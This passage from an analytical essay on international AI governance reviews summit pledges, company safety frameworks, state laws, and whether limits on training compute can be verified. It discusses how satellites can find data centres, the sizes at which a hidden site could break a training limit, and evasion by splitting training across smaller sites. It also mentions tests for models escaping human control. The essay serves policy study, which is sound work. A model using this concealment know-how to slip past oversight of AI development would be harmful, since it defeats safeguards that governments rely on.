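- In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic.
- In June 2026 officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the new executive order into effect.

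Publishing the results matters most for other countries, because a secret test can help the government that runs it but gives nobody else a reason to believe that a model is safe or that the government is checking. The Paris signatories have promised to publish their findings, so Britain's future reports will make it fairly easy to check whether they meant it.

### The international scientific report

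At Bletchley, the British government also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further reports. The full *International AI Safety Report* appeared just before the Paris summit.

The summits more plausibly led to Bengio's report than to most of the other changes. Scientists would have reviewed the evidence on AI risk anyway, but probably not at the request of so many governments at once. The report's effect on what those governments did next is harder to find. According to RUSI, the organisers of the Paris summit relegated discussion of the new report to a back room. No working group was waiting to turn its findings into limits, as there had been for the evidence on ozone.

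### Company pledges

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. Zhipu.ai signed although China's government did not endorse the Seoul Declaration. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks. Tech Monitor reported that they also agreed to stop developing a model if they could not reduce its risks. Bengio welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it.

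The promise to publish was easy for the best-known developers because OpenAI and Anthropic had both issued frameworks in 2023. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government asked companies to publish theirs before the Paris summit "unless they have already done so".

Other companies followed later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by which time 20 had signed the commitments. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They met a deadline that governments ignored, and as with Soviet emigration before the Belgrade meeting, the timing is hard to explain without it. These companies might well have published something eventually, since their competitors had, but the Seoul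 pledge very probably made them publish sooner.

Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. Each company chose its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to check the promise to stop development, except perhaps through a whistleblower.

Researchers have more systematically tested an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.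 They averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company may protect its model weights well without saying how, so security could be better than the 17 per cent score suggests. On other commitments, conduct could be worse than the scores suggest, because a company may describe a procedure that its staff neglect. The study also did not compare companies before and after they signed, or with similar companies that never signed, so it can show how far they complied but not whether the pledge changed their behaviour.

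American companies made another round of promises in September 2026, this time to Trump, by signing a "morally binding" accord to "self-police", according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). The accord is a pledge by companies rather than an agreement between states, but it now has deadlines, which the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds largely lacked beyond the next summit. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. It is too early to know whether they have done so.

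### Laws that repeat the promises

Some promises that governments and companies made in declarations have become law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

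The American state laws resemble the Seoul commitments closely enough that a connection is plausible. Once a dozen companies had published frameworks, legislators could require everyone to do what the leading companies already did, and those companies could hardly object that it was impossible. This would fit the stepping-stone argument, except that state legislatures took the next step instead of the governments that signed. But legislators also had other reasons to act, including public alarm about AI, and might have demanded something similar without Seoul.

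The case that declarations changed behaviour is weaker for China, which began building its AI regulations before the Bletchley summit. Sheehan writes that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models. The early rules were meant to preserve the government's control over information online.

The state laws also make it harder to judge the Paris Call's effect. California already required OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the Call's best-known signatories, to publish frameworks and report incidents when they signed. If they keep doing so, they will be acting in line with those parts of the Call, but this won't show that the Call had any effect. The promises may add more for smaller signatories such as Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, because the American laws target the largest developers.

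## Which kinds of AI promise could hold without enforcement

Governments have made or discussed three kinds of promise about AI: to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, to tell one another about serious incidents, and to limit the training of the most capable models. These promises demand very different things of states, but all three could appear in the same sort of text, without inspectors or penalties. Whether states would keep each one depends on what they would give up by doing so, who could notice a breach, and how much a breach would harm a government that relied on the promise.

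| | Human control of nuclear launch | Reporting serious incidents | Limits on training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state gives up | Some speed, and retaliation that works without its leaders | Secrecy about its failures and weak points | Possibly a large military and economic lead |
| Whether others can see a breach | Hardly ever | Only if the effects cross a border or someone leaks | Often for large data centres, seldom for small ones or software |
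| Who inside could expose it | A few officers and engineers | Company staff, customers, security researchers | Thousands of researchers and technicians |
| Harm from misplaced trust | Misreading a rival in a crisis | Mistaking silence for safety | Falling behind, perhaps permanently |

### Human control of nuclear launch

When Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, neither gave up anything he is known to have wanted. A machine that launched by mistake would expose its own country to retaliation, so a government has good reason to keep humans in charge whatever its rivals do. In the earlier model of a repeated promise, this means T (the payoff from cheating undetected) is no higher than R (the payoff when both sides comply), so the promise holds without monitoring. Orbital bombs were a similar case in the 1960s.

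That is fortunate, because monitoring would be nearly hopeless. Satellites can't photograph the software in a command bunker, and the few people who know how it works would risk severe punishment by talking. The promise is weakest for a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders. It might want a system that could retaliate without them, and it could probably build one in secret.

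Misplaced trust in this promise would do limited harm, since nobody disarms in return for it. The danger would come in a crisis, if one side expected the other's officers to question a false alarm when no officer was involved in the decision.

The broader understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen may be harder to keep. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the American treasury secretary describing two different rules. The first requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second forbids AI to act alone in "major military actions". The second rule is narrower and fairly close to the nuclear promise. Armies would be tempted to interpret the first loosely, because it would also cover weapons that have to react faster than a person can.

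### Reporting serious incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical sentences the two governments published. Neither sentence defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds no such details. The governments have therefore promised to create a channel, but they have not yet promised to use it in any particular case.

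A real duty to report would require a government to give up some secrecy. It would give up little when an incident has already affected other countries, because the victims will notice anyway. It would give up more when a report would reveal a weakness an attacker could exploit, and most when a report would reveal a project the government has promised not to run. Soviet officials lied about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk because the truth would have exposed a banned weapons programme. A reporting rule is therefore likely to work best for accidents in lawful, publicly known activities.

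More people could expose a breach of an AI promise than a breach in a nuclear command system. Company employees, customers and independent security researchers may all learn of an incident, and some American states already require developers to report serious ones. But a government that receives such a report may decide not to pass it to a rival.

If governments wrongly trusted a promise to report AI incidents, the main harm would be that they took silence as a sign of safety. A precise list of reportable events would help, because a government that hid a listed event could not later claim that it hadn't seemed serious enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, describes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, based partly on incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation. The yearly reports under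 the Biological Weapons Convention suggest that a deadline isn't sufficient, since in most years fewer than half of the parties filed one. But the temptation to hide ordinary incidents is weak, so even a small chance of exposure may be enough to get them reported.

### Limits on training frontier models

A limit on training requires much greater sacrifices. A government that complied might give up better weapons, stronger cyber defences and faster economic growth, and it would lose most if a rival secretly kept training.

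Outsiders could see part of a breach, because developers train frontier models in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of these sites in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. With concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed, though the largest would be difficult to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller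 sites.

Whether a site of that size matters depends on where governments set the limit. Most proposals count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, so a site with N chips reaches a limit of C operations after about

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times 4\times 10^{14}}\ \text{seconds}$$

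Applied to the limits in four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, this gives the following rough times for a hidden site to break the rule:

| Hidden site | Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years |

Anyone breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training compute would need a site so large that others would have a good chance of seeing it, but a site that looks like a supermarket would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

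If governments chose the high limit, they would have to keep lowering it to keep the same capabilities out of reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If the trend continued, the limit would eventually be too low for satellites to be of much use.

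The research behind this trend is even harder to detect. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), developers produced about half of the technical innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Testing whether an idea also works in a large model usually takes far more chips, which makes the later stages of research easier to detect.

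Insiders are therefore the best hope of exposing a small or well-hidden project. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Governments could reward them, as the American securities regulator does by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. That matters because an engineer in a secret state project in China would probably have to flee before speaking out, as Pasechnik did, while one at an American company can talk to a journalist or a member of Congress.

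False assurance would do more damage here than with the other two promises, because a government that trusted a rival's promise and paused its own development might not discover that the rival had broken that promise until it was too late to catch up.

### When a short lead may be decisive

In the worked example for the Outer Space Treaty, a government did better by keeping its promise if the yearly chance of being caught was above 0.11. That detection threshold was calculated with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 after cooperation collapses, and a weight of d = 0.9 on the next year. The table below shows how the threshold changes under assumptions that may suit AI better.

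| Change from the earlier example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| Cheating brings a bigger advantage (T = 7) | 0.22 |
| The government cares much less about the future (d = 0.5) | 1 |
| Both of these | 2, so no monitoring is enough |
| Governments expect a race to be disastrous (P = −5) | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.5 |

A threshold of 1 means that other states must catch cheating every time. A threshold of 2 is impossible to meet, because the government would cheat even if it were certain to be caught at the end of the first period.

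Governments are likely to be in this position if they think a short lead in AI will be decisive. The advantage from cheating looks enormous, which raises T. Cooperation in later years looks nearly worthless because one side will already have won, which lowers d. A government that holds this belief, correctly or not, will be tempted to cheat and will expect its rival to be tempted too.

Fear has the opposite effect. If both governments believe that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe, they have much more to lose if the agreement collapses. The threshold for a training limit therefore depends heavily on whether leaders see advanced AI mainly as a prize or as a danger. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure what a lead in AI is worth.

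The model also assumes that a state can still punish a cheat after catching it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader has to discover this in time to restart. That restart is the agreement's only penalty. In this example, only a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is needed to deter cheating.

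But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret project would progress faster the later it began. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader would then have to monitor about twice as intensively to keep the same 32 per cent chance. In the example, the monitoring needed costs more than either country gains from cooperation once the pause has lasted about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

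Deterring a government from cheating also takes less monitoring than protecting against one that cheats anyway. At the 32 per cent detection level, such a government would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the example. A government that saw losing the lead as a threat to its survival would hardly accept the lower level of monitoring.

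Gan's result depends on the same belief in a decisive lead. In the example, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still not be the first to develop AI better than human experts in every field, so its temporary lead would matter only if it could use that lead in the meantime. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and so far that lead has not let the United States dictate terms to China. This is some reason to doubt that a short lead is decisive today, though it may become decisive once AI does most AI research.

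### The case for verification from the start

Some researchers conclude that a limit on frontier AI needs inspectors from the first day. Their most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They expect superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every intellectual task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt.

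The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Since a hidden site could break such a low limit in days, the draft relies mainly on controlling chips. Any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how owners used the chips, and a technical body would track new chips from the factory. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and restrict research that advanced general AI capabilities or made the rules harder to verify.

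The drafters don't think governments could start with voluntary declarations, because some owners would refuse to declare their chips, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Waiting would make the problem worse, because chips would spread and governments might build secret data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same.

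The tools are only partly ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent verification methods. Three still need considerable research: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could use these much sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that most methods would take years to develop, but think physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, though a state might still evade them by training one model across several smaller sites.

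An inspector close enough to verify a training run might also learn its secrets. Kennedy's advisers faced the same problem with spy satellites. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the training run in a data centre that both sides trust, but building one would also require a good deal of cooperation.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security arrangements. They credit inspections with much of the success of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, and blame the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention on its lack of inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise considers the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) looks instead to START, under which two hostile powers monitored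 each other intensively.

Their own cases show that inspection is less dependable than this suggests. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed the breach afterwards. Syria used chemical weapons despite inspections. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year because of Western support for Ukraine. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but Scher notes that none ever has. Selection is also a problem here, because states that accept inspectors may already have been more willing to comply.

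Some AI agreements could hold without verification, although Wasil and colleagues expect it to be "a necessary foundation for any international agreement" on AI. Governments have good reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch even if nobody checks, and they kept nuclear weapons out of orbit under the Outer Space Treaty without verification. For limits on AI training, however, the Soviet germ weapons programme is a closer precedent than that treaty, because a secret AI project could be just as tempting and nearly as hard to detect.

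Verification also matters because the draft treaty would let states attack facilities that were developing superintelligence, as a last resort and on "credible evidence". Without inspectors, a wrongly accused government would find it hard to prove its innocence before an attack.

### The case for starting with modest steps

Other writers think that demanding full verification would leave governments with no agreement for years. Sheehan calls the alternative "AI safety in parallel", because the United States and China would each act for its own security, whatever the other did. Their technical talks would cover tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer even if it also made the model 2 per cent more capable. But Sheehan would not offer Beijing anything in return for improving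 safety, such as access to American chips, because a government that improved safety only as a concession would do it badly.

In the model's terms, Sheehan selects steps that each country would want to take even if the others didn't. They hold for the same reason as a ban on useless weapons, and they need no monitoring. But they can't make a government hold back when it thinks doing so would lose it the lead. Sheehan admits that the approach "might well prove insufficient" as the technology develops and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

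James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank, doubts that governments can reach even modest agreements. He argues that they first have to share a sense of danger and agree to act on it, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He says they also need lasting thresholds, like the range and payload limits in an agreement on missile exports, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to write an equivalent. He therefore thinks new AI treaties are premature and would rather amend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Since he wrote, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks, which meets one of his objections but not the one about thresholds.

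*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that it may be too early for AI arms control, but that governments could already use confidence-building measures, as the superpowers did during the Cold War. The Helsinki Final Act partly supports this. States gave notice of large military exercises long before they accepted inspectors, and the early rules gave them a basis for stricter ones.

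But the inspectors came eleven years later, after a change of leadership in Moscow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear inspection system also took decades to build. Even the quick ozone negotiations took two and a half years to move from a convention without limits to a protocol with limits. Washington and Beijing needed more than two years after their first AI talks to announce an incident channel. If a pause can become unworkable after 19 months, as in Gan's example, governments may not have time to build trust gradually.

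Cold War cooperation on safety was also harder than it might seem. Hatz describes a study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple techniques were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical work and considerable trust because each side risked exposing secrets. Because Sheehan's discussions don't depend on trust, they may have to stay fairly general.

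The two camps are closer on the first steps than on the goal. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty suggests that the United States and China might begin with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs, and only afterwards negotiate verified limits. Sheehan could accept much of this. The camps disagree over whether governments should design and test inspections now, before they want them. The case for starting now is stronger, because Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both expect the technical work to take years. That work would not commit either country to a limit, and without it, governments that suddenly wanted a limit would have to rely on each other's word.

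### Where the historical comparisons weaken

Governments ran the weapons programmes that earlier treaties restricted, but private companies develop most frontier AI. A government that promised to limit training would need laws or contracts to make companies comply, and might not know what every company was doing. Private involvement also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a violation. When hackers based in China broke into companies after the 2015 cyber pledge, outsiders could not always tell whether the government had sent them, and a government could similarly blame a secret training run on a company. But companies' rivals, investors and departing staff may reveal things that a military laboratory could keep secret.

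AI also changes much faster than most earlier weapons. The Outer Space Treaty's wording was tested within a month, when officials had to decide whether part of an orbit counted as an orbit, but the physics stayed the same. A numerical limit on AI training becomes less meaningful each year as methods improve. MIRI's draft therefore lets its technical body change the numbers unless the United States or China vetoes the change. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided the problem by using purpose as its test. An AI agreement would have to choose between a numerical limit, which inspectors can check but which needs regular revision, and a test of purpose, which lasts but makes violations hard to prove.

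Withdrawal could also happen faster than other states could respond. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. Finke recommends four months, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. One company has built a large data centre in about four months. A longer notice period makes a sudden exit less dangerous for the states that stay, but makes governments less willing to join.

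AI's civilian and military uses overlap more than those of nuclear missiles did. The same chips can run a chatbot, help design a drug or train a model that finds weaknesses in military networks. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are being used for. Vaccine plants present the same problem, though data centres are easier to find.

There has also been no event that produced agreement about the danger of AI, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz notes that many scholars see this lack of agreement as a reason to doubt that nuclear institutions would work for AI. It also matters for the threshold, because governments that don't expect a race to be disastrous see less to lose by starting one.

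Finally, insiders may become less useful for exposing violations. Defectors revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme, which had employed tens of thousands of people, and a secret AI project today would also need skilled staff. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time governments conclude an agreement. Inspectors could monitor such systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people. But a government could easily copy the systems and run them in secret, and a project with a handful of human staff would have far fewer people who might defect.
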